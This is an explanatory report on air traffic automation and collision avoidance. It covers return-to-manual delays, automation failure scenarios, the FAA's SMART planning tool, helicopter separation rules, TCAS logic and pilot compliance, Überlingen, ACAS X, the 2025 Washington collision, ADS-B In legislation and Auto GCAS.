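Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) have since measured the delay more precisely, testing 204 students in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. For half the students, the computer highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided whether to act. For the others, the computer resolved conflicts automatically. It missed six of 30 conflicts in both conditions.

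Students with the automatic system took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts it had missed, but the share they resolved did not differ significantly between the groups. How dangerous that delay would be depends on how fast the aircraft are closing. Two jets meeting head-on close three miles in 12.1 seconds, more than half the en-route minimum separation, while a jet overtaking another at 30 knots gains only a tenth of a mile.

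The participants were students rather than controllers, and the simulated sector usually held only about eight aircraft. The automation also failed on a fifth of conflicts, far more often than any air traffic service would accept. Real controllers would have more skill but much less reason to expect a failure. The direction of the effect is consistent across these experiments, but the size of the delay could be quite different in a working control room.

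### If the automation stops

A missed conflict involves two aircraft, but if the whole system stops, controllers may have to take over dozens at once. There are two opposing views of what they could do then.

On the pessimistic view, controllers cannot take over work that they could never have done by hand. If a sector holds three times as many aircraft as a person can manage, skill, alertness and a good display will not make the traffic manageable. Homola's manual runs support this, since people failed at triple density even when they had been in charge from the start and a computer was still finding the conflicts. The National Research Council warned of this situation with its 1998 model, in which the time required exceeds the time available.

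Wiener and Curry worried that people in cockpits tend to become less reliable as a backup when the automation is more reliable. *Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (Shorrock and Straeter, 2004), a EUROCONTROL report that drew on interviews with 30 air traffic staff, raises the same worry about control rooms.

The optimistic view is that controllers would not have to take over all the traffic. A second automatic system, independent of the first, could keep the aircraft apart for several minutes while controllers stopped new ones from entering. The traffic would then thin out until controllers could handle it.

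Suppose a sector holds 60 aircraft, spread evenly along routes that take 15 minutes to cross. If no more enter, 28 will be left after eight minutes and 18 after ten and a half. In Homola's tests, the algorithm resolved conflicts up to eight minutes ahead, so if it stopped, the aircraft should stay clear of each other for about that long. The 28 aircraft left would still exceed the normal limit, and the second system would have to cover the remaining two and a half minutes.

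Resolving conflicts further ahead would close the gap, but it would also turn more aircraft unnecessarily. Erzberger had chosen eight minutes because earlier predictions were more likely to be false alarms. The calculation also assumes that the predictions are right, although late or missed detection was the main cause of trouble in the NASA simulation. Neighbouring sectors must also still be working to take the aircraft that leave.

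Like the redundant channels of an autoland system, the second system has to be independent enough that the same fault doesn't disable both. On 28 August 2023, the computer that processes flight plans for Britain's air traffic service received a plan containing two waypoints with the same name and shut down. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too. NATS then restricted traffic to what its staff could process by hand. Controllers still had radar and radios, and aircraft stayed safely apart, but the restrictions disrupted travel for more than 700,000 passengers.

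That failure partly supports both views. The backup did not help, but thinning the traffic worked because controllers had been separating the aircraft all along and the sectors never held more than they could manage. A service that used automation to go far beyond that limit would need proof that its second layer could keep the aircraft separated until the traffic thinned, and the NASA simulations do not provide it. The optimistic view is more convincing for modest increases in traffic, where people could still handle most of the aircraft in the sector.

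### SMART

The United States has begun using AI to plan air traffic, but not to separate aircraft. The FAA awarded the contract for the system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), to Air Space Intelligence in June 2026. It began limited use around Washington on 21 September, as the first step in a national rollout. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, reports that SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing.

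SMART predicts where demand will exceed what an airport or block of airspace can handle, then recommends different departure times or routes. FAA staff must review the recommendations, and the system does not control aircraft. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), SMART is part of a larger platform that managers at the agency's national command centre will use to balance traffic with capacity. The agency hopes to spot problems days, weeks or months ahead.

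The FAA says SMART identifies "potential conflicts" before they occur. These are mainly clashes between schedules and capacity, such as too many flights due at one airport during a storm, though the term could be misread as meaning pairs of aircraft about to collide. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated.

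A failure of SMART would be much less serious than a failure of the Advanced Airspace Concept, because people have hours to question a poor recommendation and missing one usually causes only a delay. If a wrong forecast sends too many aircraft into a sector, controllers can still slow the flow or hold flights on the ground.

The risk would grow if SMART filled more of the airspace. The FAA wants it to increase capacity as well as reduce delays. Smoothing out peaks should make controllers' work easier, but adding flights between the peaks would leave them less slack when something went wrong. The promised savings in time and fuel are still forecasts, since by early December the system had been in use for only a little over two months, in one area.

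### Helicopters and visual separation

The FAA is adding computers to flight planning and has also stopped relying on visual separation in one of the riskier situations near airports. Under visual separation, a pilot who can see another aircraft agrees to stay clear of it, and the controller no longer has to keep the two a set distance apart.

On 18 March 2026, the FAA suspended visual separation where helicopters cross the paths of aircraft arriving at or departing from busier airports. Controllers must use radar to keep the helicopters and other aircraft a specified distance apart, horizontally or vertically. The FAA said the change followed a year-long review prompted by the January 2025 collision near Washington. The head of the agency said the review had found an "overreliance" on pilots seeing and avoiding each other.

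The FAA gave two recent examples. On 27 February, an American Airlines flight had clearance to land at San Antonio when a police helicopter crossed its final approach. On 2 March, a helicopter crossed the final approach of a Beechcraft 99 at Burbank in the same way. In both cases the aircraft were converging until the helicopter turned away.

Looking out for other aircraft is a weak safeguard here, and training cannot fully fix it. An aircraft on a steady collision course stays at almost the same point in the windscreen, so its movement doesn't catch the pilot's eye, and at night its lights can blend into those of a city. The pilot may also be watching the wrong aircraft. A helicopter at 100 knots crossing the path of an airliner at 140 knots at a right angle closes on it at about 172 knots, so the gap shrinks by a nautical mile every 21 seconds. If a minimum distance is required, the controller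 can act on a shrinking gap before either crew has seen the other aircraft.

The FAA issued a permanent version of the rule on 24 November, to take effect on 24 December. The FAA's *Helicopter Separation Procedures* (2026) says the reason was a medium risk that was trending towards high. It describes the interim rule as an effective remedy but gives no figures to support this. The rule also covers powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly on wings. Pilots of other aircraft can still accept visual separation from each other. Walsh's *FAA Makes Helicopter Separation Ban Permanent* (2026) reports that a second notice updates the guidance on when controllers should warn pilots about nearby traffic.

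The rule gives more work to controllers, who are already in short supply, and it uses up airspace. Helicopter pilots who used to cross an approach path immediately may now have to wait or take another route. The FAA also expects some disruption to airline flights when helicopters on urgent medical or police missions need priority.

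## Last-moment collision avoidance

TCAS is the last safeguard when controllers and pilots have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It can detect only aircraft with a working transponder, a radio that answers electronic queries with the aircraft's altitude. A resolution advisory (RA) comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. In that time, the crew has to move the aircraft a few hundred feet up or down.

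### How TCAS chooses a command

TCAS queries nearby transponders about once a second. It works out the distance from how long each reply takes, then divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to closest approach. Two jets 6.25 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 25 seconds. If one aircraft closes slowly on another, the calculated time can be long even when they are dangerously near each other, so TCAS also reacts when the distance becomes too small.

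TCAS first issues a traffic alert. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic", and the crew look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. If the time to closest approach keeps falling and the two aircraft are also likely to pass too close vertically, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA). The thresholds are lower at low altitude because longer warnings near airports would cause too many needless alerts.

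| Altitude (feet) | Traffic alert (seconds before closest approach) | RA (seconds before closest approach) |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1,000 above the ground | 20 | None |
| About 1,000 to 2,350 above the ground | 25 | 15 |
| 2,350 above the ground to 5,000 | 30 | 20 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 | 25 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 | 30 |
| Above 20,000 | 48 | 35 |

To choose an RA, TCAS calculates how far apart the two aircraft would pass if its own aircraft climbed and if it descended. Where possible, it selects a direction that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude, then the gentlest command that gives enough vertical separation, typically 300 to 700 feet. It never commands a turn, because its antenna can't measure the other aircraft's direction precisely enough.

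If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio. The first unit to select a direction transmits it to the other, which must select the opposite. If both select the same direction simultaneously, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its selection. TCAS keeps recalculating and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the command.

These calculations assume that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and pulls up or pushes down at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If TCAS later strengthens or reverses the command, they allow only two and a half seconds for the pilot to respond.

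### What a slow response costs

A climb of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second. Accelerating upward at a quarter of g, an aircraft in level flight reaches that rate in 3.1 seconds and gains about 39 feet on the way. With 25 seconds' warning and a 5-second delay before the climb begins, it has 16.9 seconds left at the full rate and gains about 422 more feet, for a total of roughly 460. With a 10-second delay, the total is about 335 feet.

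| Warning (seconds) | Height gained after a 5-second delay (feet) | After 8 seconds | After 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 710 | 635 | 585 |
| 25 | 460 | 385 | 335 |
| 15 | 210 | 135 | 85 |

Responding five seconds later reduces the climb by 125 feet in every row, but the loss matters far more when the warning is short. Safety analysts usually define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. A crew with 15 seconds' warning who take 10 of them to respond cannot climb clear of that zone if the other aircraft stays at their original altitude. TCAS can partly make up for the delay by commanding a steeper climb, and the other aircraft may be descending.

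### What crews do

Early simulator tests suggested that the five-second assumption was realistic. *TCAS from a Human Factors Point of View* (Chappell, 1988) reports on sixteen Boeing 727 crews who flew simulated airline trips with the same traffic conflicts. They began to respond within five seconds to 58 of 59 RAs, always in the correct direction. Aircraft came within 200 feet vertically and 1,000 feet horizontally of each other four times in 32 flights without TCAS, and never in 96 flights with it. However, crews responded more slowly when the command took them through the other aircraft's altitude.

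The crews had just been trained on TCAS, and they met several conflicts in a ten-hour day. Real RAs are much rarer. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) found one RA for every 6,567 flight hours in radar data covering more than nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. At that rate, a pilot who flies 750 hours a year would get one about every nine years.

The two EUROCONTROL researchers checked whether each aircraft had reached the vertical speed that TCAS commanded. Eight seconds after the resolution advisory (RA), crews had followed 38% of the commands. The response was too weak in 24%, the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction in 34%, and the response was excessive in 4%. Among RAs that lasted at least 12 seconds, crews had followed 55% by then.

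These figures understated how well some pilots responded. A crew in level flight that takes the permitted five seconds and then pushes down at a quarter of g needs 8.1 seconds to reach the commanded descent rate, and a climbing crew needs longer. The original method could also count a crew as going the wrong way when it was still descending but had already begun to pull up.

A later edition, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), added a method that accounted for the aircraft's initial vertical speed, the five-second delay and the time needed to accelerate. This method counted a response as opposite only if the vertical speed had changed in the wrong direction. The table compares the two methods.

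| Response | Original method, 8 seconds | Original method, 12 seconds | Revised method, 8 seconds | Revised method, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak or none | 24% | 17% | 40% | 34% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Nearly all the apparent wrong-way responses disappeared, but barely more than half of the RAs counted as followed. Radar also limits the precision of the result. The system updated the data every four seconds and received no exact time for the start of an RA, so a measurement labelled "8 seconds" could come several seconds later, which would make pilots look quicker than they were. The software that smooths radar tracks has the opposite effect, because it lags behind changes in vertical speed. Michalski and Drozdowski thought recordings from the aircraft would settle which method was better,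 but airlines rarely share them.

About two-thirds of the RAs were commands to level off. TCAS often issues this command when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. TCAS does not take the assigned altitude into account. A weak response in such a case may do little harm, because the aircraft was already due to level off.

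Crews did worst on the more urgent commands. By the revised method, they followed 30% of climb RAs and 34% of descend RAs at eight seconds. Of 38 crews who were flying level when they received a climb or descend RA, only two followed it properly, and 24 made no measurable response. Of the 35 crews who had not responded to a climb RA at eight seconds, none was following it four seconds later, although 13 of those RAs had ended by then.

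Slowness alone therefore does not explain how many of these pilots responded. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they would miss it. Michalski and Drozdowski doubted that this was the main explanation, because compliance was also poor at high altitude, where aircraft close faster and are harder to see. They did not study the pilots' reasons. FlightGlobal reported that the international pilots' association had warned crews not to assume that the aircraft they can see is the one on the TCAS display.

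In the close encounters, the four crews who followed a descend RA passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of 407 feet. Twelve who responded too weakly averaged 295 feet, and two still going the wrong way averaged 60. These differences are in the expected direction, but there are too few cases to measure the effect, and the radar data cannot show how many collisions better responses would prevent. In a two-week sample of about 122,000 airline flights, some had no RA protection at all. TCAS was not operating on 1.4%, and on another 0.6% the equipment reported a setting that gives traffic alerts but no RAs.

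### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS and were flying at 36,000 feet. The times below come from the BFU's investigation.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic alert |
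| 43 | Controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 29 | Controller again tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | Aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet |

The controller in Zurich was working two screens while his colleague rested. Technicians had switched off part of his conflict warning system and the main telephone lines for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes ahead but could not reach him by phone. When he noticed it himself, he told the other crew to descend, which would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. He did not know that TCAS had told the Boeing crew to descend too.

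The Tupolev crew had already begun to descend when they received their own RA to climb. One pilot pointed out the contradiction, but they kept following the controller. The crew's instructions were unclear about whether the RA or the controller took priority. By the earlier arithmetic, two aircraft that started level and followed their RAs with 36 seconds' warning would have passed almost 1,500 feet apart.

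The danger of conflicting instructions had been clear since January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a resolution advisory (RA) to climb. The violent manoeuvre that followed injured about 100 people.

After Überlingen, ICAO stated explicitly that a crew must follow an RA even if a controller says otherwise, and must never manoeuvre against it. Engineers also improved the logic for reversing an RA when one aircraft moves opposite to what TCAS expects. The rule matters because coordinated RAs protect both aircraft only if both crews comply. A crew that ignores its RA and stays level gives up its share of the separation, while one that manoeuvres against its RA can cancel out the other aircraft's escape.

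### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus connected TCAS to the autopilot to remove the need for a prompt manual response. According to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, a traffic alert arms a special mode and an RA activates it. The autopilot then flies a vertical speed slightly beyond the minimum TCAS commands. If the pilot is flying by hand, the flight director's bars show the same manoeuvre. The crew can disconnect the autopilot and use the ordinary procedure at any time.

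In data from more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights, Airbus found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories (RAs). All A350s and A380s have the system. When Airbus published the article, airlines had activated it on just over 30% of A320-family and A330 aircraft, although some of the others needed no new equipment. A related function prevents many level-off RAs by slowing the climb or descent when a traffic alert occurs near the assigned altitude.

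SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme, simulated a large set of encounters to estimate the benefit of automatic responses for all airliners. Its *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* (2011) gives the results as a risk ratio, the risk of a near mid-air collision with TCAS as a percentage of the risk without it. With pilots responding by hand, the ratio was 32.3%, assuming that a fifth of them ignored their RAs and the rest responded perfectly. The table shows the ratio if every aircraft with TCAS had the automatic response and manoeuvred at a quarter of g.

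| Delay before the autopilot responds (seconds) | If pilots who ignored RAs still prevent a response | If the autopilot follows every RA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.3% | 11.6% |
| 4 | 30.9% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 33.0% | 15.5% |
| 7 | 38.6% | 22.9% |

Almost all the benefit came from aircraft following RAs that pilots would have ignored. At a four-second delay, greater precision alone cut the ratio by only 1.4 percentage points. A slow autopilot could do harm, because the model applied the same delay when TCAS strengthened or reversed a command, and pilots are supposed to respond to those changes faster. SESAR therefore recommended a delay of no more than four seconds.

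Pilots might still not let the autopilot follow the commands they used to ignore. Amy Pritchett, who had earlier studied cockpit alerts on parallel approaches, tested this with airline pilots in a simulator linked to simulated air traffic control. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports that the pilots flew in a busy stream of arrivals to Dallas/Fort Worth and that the researchers urged them to use their best judgement.

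Pritchett and Fleming found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of the time an RA was active, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. A training programme helped, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. The automatic response raised the share of runs with full compliance, but it greatly reduced the share of time pilots complied when TCAS told them to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

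Pritchett (2014), in *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?*, reports that pilots in an earlier study left the automatic response to resolution advisories (RAs) on in 83% of runs. They generally disconnected it when the RA was confusing and a controller had told them something different, as happened at Überlingen. Afterwards, they struggled to remember which autopilot modes had been active before the RA, and the manoeuvre had in effect erased the controller's assigned speed or altitude targets.

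*Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) confirms that pilots disengaged the automation in some of the same situations in which they had historically resisted flying the manoeuvre by hand. The European model's best case is therefore too optimistic, because it assumes that every aircraft complies. Automation did increase full compliance, though, so the model's worst case is probably too pessimistic. Automation should help most when pilots hesitate and least when they believe the command is wrong.

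### ACAS X

TCAS relies on rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand over many years. For its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had a computer work out the best command for each situation in advance. Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues described the method in 2012.

1. Engineers describe an encounter by a few quantities, including the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until they are closest horizontally and the command already in force.
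2. They estimate how likely each situation is to lead to any other a second later. This allows for the other aircraft changing course and for pilots taking different times to respond.
3. They set a very high cost for a near mid-air collision and much smaller costs for alerting, strengthening a command or reversing it.
4. A computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards one second at a time. For every situation, it finds the expected cost of each possible command, assuming the best choices afterwards, and stores the results in a table.
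5. In flight, the equipment estimates the current situation, allowing for errors in its sensors, and selects the command with the lowest expected cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.01. Early in an encounter, the chance of a near collision might be 0.1% if the system alerts now and 0.2% if it waits a second. The expected penalty is 0.011 for alerting and 0.002 for waiting, so the system waits. A few seconds later, the chances might be 0.5% if it alerts and 4% if it waits. The expected penalties are now 0.015 and 0.04, so it issues an RA.

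This makes the trade-off between safety and avoiding needless alerts explicit. If pilots get too many alerts, engineers can raise the penalty for an alert and recompute the table instead of rewriting the rules. Smith (2023) adds that ACAS X can use radar and cameras as well as transponder replies, and that engineers can adapt it to particular kinds of aircraft. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and there are others for drones and helicopters.

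The table's advice depends on the accuracy of the model used to compute it. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues compared an early version of the table with manoeuvres mathematically proven to be safe and found some situations in which its advice could allow a near collision. Pilots also do not always follow the advice. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) warned that simulations can underestimate the risk of collision if they assume pilots are equally likely to respond in every encounter. The European radar data support this concern, because crews told to leave level flight responded far less often than those told to level off.

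ACAS Xa gives airline pilots much the same spoken commands as TCAS, and pilots still have to carry them out in time. Fewer needless alerts might make pilots more willing to obey the rest, but would also make resolution advisories (RAs) even rarer and more surprising.

### Washington, January 2025

An American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Washington at 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025. The jet was half a mile from the airport and about 300 feet above the Potomac, too low for a resolution advisory (RA). According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, oversight and risk management contributed to the accident.

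TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories (RAs) below about 1,000 feet because an aircraft told to descend at that height could hit the ground, and because the dense traffic around an airport would trigger many alerts while crews were busy landing. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* notes that the jet's TCAS worked as designed and gave a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision. The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting system.

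The jet's crew could do little in response to their traffic alert. The controller had not told them about the helicopter, and they could not hear its crew, who were on a different frequency. FAA guidance also forbade crews to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone, according to an NTSB presentation (2026). The flight recorder shows that the jet's nose began to rise sharply only about a second before impact.

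The helicopter's crew, who were responsible for avoiding the jet, thought they could see it. But they were flying above the maximum altitude for their route, and another transmission blocked part of an instruction to pass behind the jet.

An RA might have saved both aircraft. Fifteen seconds before the collision, the jet was descending at 700 feet per minute. If TCAS had told its crew to climb then, and they had responded after 5 seconds as TCAS assumes, the jet would have been about 280 feet higher at the point where the aircraft met. If they had taken 10 seconds to respond, it would have been only about 100 feet higher. Lowering the altitude limit would help only if crews responded quickly, and it would also allow alerts during many normal landings.

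Giving the command to the helicopter avoids part of this difficulty. In simulations by NTSB investigators, equipping the helicopter with an unfinished version of ACAS Xr, the variant for rotorcraft, reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 50% without any change to the jet's altitude limits, according to NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026). The result depends on a simulated crew responding to the command, so it doesn't show how often the equipment would succeed in real flights.

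### The ALERT Act and the ROTOR Act

Congress has concentrated on simpler equipment. Most aircraft in busy US airspace already have to broadcast their position, which is called ADS-B Out. ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and shows pilots the aircraft around them. It can also announce where to look, for example "Traffic, two o'clock, high, two miles, descending". NTSB simulations indicated that such a system would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the Washington collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

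The House of Representatives had drafted the ALERT Act, and the Senate had drafted a competing bill, the ROTOR Act. On 7 December 2026, leaders of four congressional committees announced a compromise that combines parts of both, as Corry (2026) reports in *USA lawmakers push ADS-B In collision-avoidance mandate toward 2031*. It keeps the ROTOR Act's name. The compromise was not yet law on 8 December, according to EconoTimes' *Congressional Package Would Require ADS-B In by Dec. 31, 2031* (2026), so the ALERT Act had not become law either.

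The ROTOR Act would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that already have to carry ADS-B Out. It would also narrow an exception that lets military aircraft fly near busy airports without broadcasting their position, so that routine and training flights no longer qualify, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026).

ADS-B In would have roughly tripled the jet crew's warning time, but it mainly helps pilots find other aircraft and does not choose or coordinate an escape maneuver. Pilots would still have to identify the right aircraft at night and decide whether to break off a landing. They would need clear rules for when an alert justifies doing so.

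### When the pilot has almost no time left

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) steers a fighter aircraft away from the ground only when the pilot has almost no time left to do so. The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the system, which entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and later on the F-35. Before then, about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths had come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. Some pilots had lost consciousness in hard turns, and others had become disoriented or concentrated too long on a target.

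Auto GCAS continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path comes within a small safety margin of the ground, the system takes control, flies the recovery, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

The hardest part was choosing when the system should act. Fighter pilots deliberately dive at the ground and fly low through valleys, so they would switch off a system that interfered too early. Flight tests suggested that pilots in control had nearly always begun their own recovery by about 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, so a system that waited until then would rarely interrupt them. Markers on the pilot's display move toward each other as the automatic recovery approaches, and the pilot can prevent or stop it by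 holding a switch on the control stick.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 dived at more than 650 knots while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, and the pilot regained consciousness. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving at least 11 F-16s and 12 pilots. Nobody can prove that all of them would have crashed, but a pilot who has not begun to pull up with 1.5 seconds left is unlikely to recover unaided.

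Auto GCAS depends on accurate position data and an accurate terrain map, and the map may leave out towers and buildings. Its task is simpler than that of TCAS because the ground does not move and no other pilot can maneuver the wrong way.
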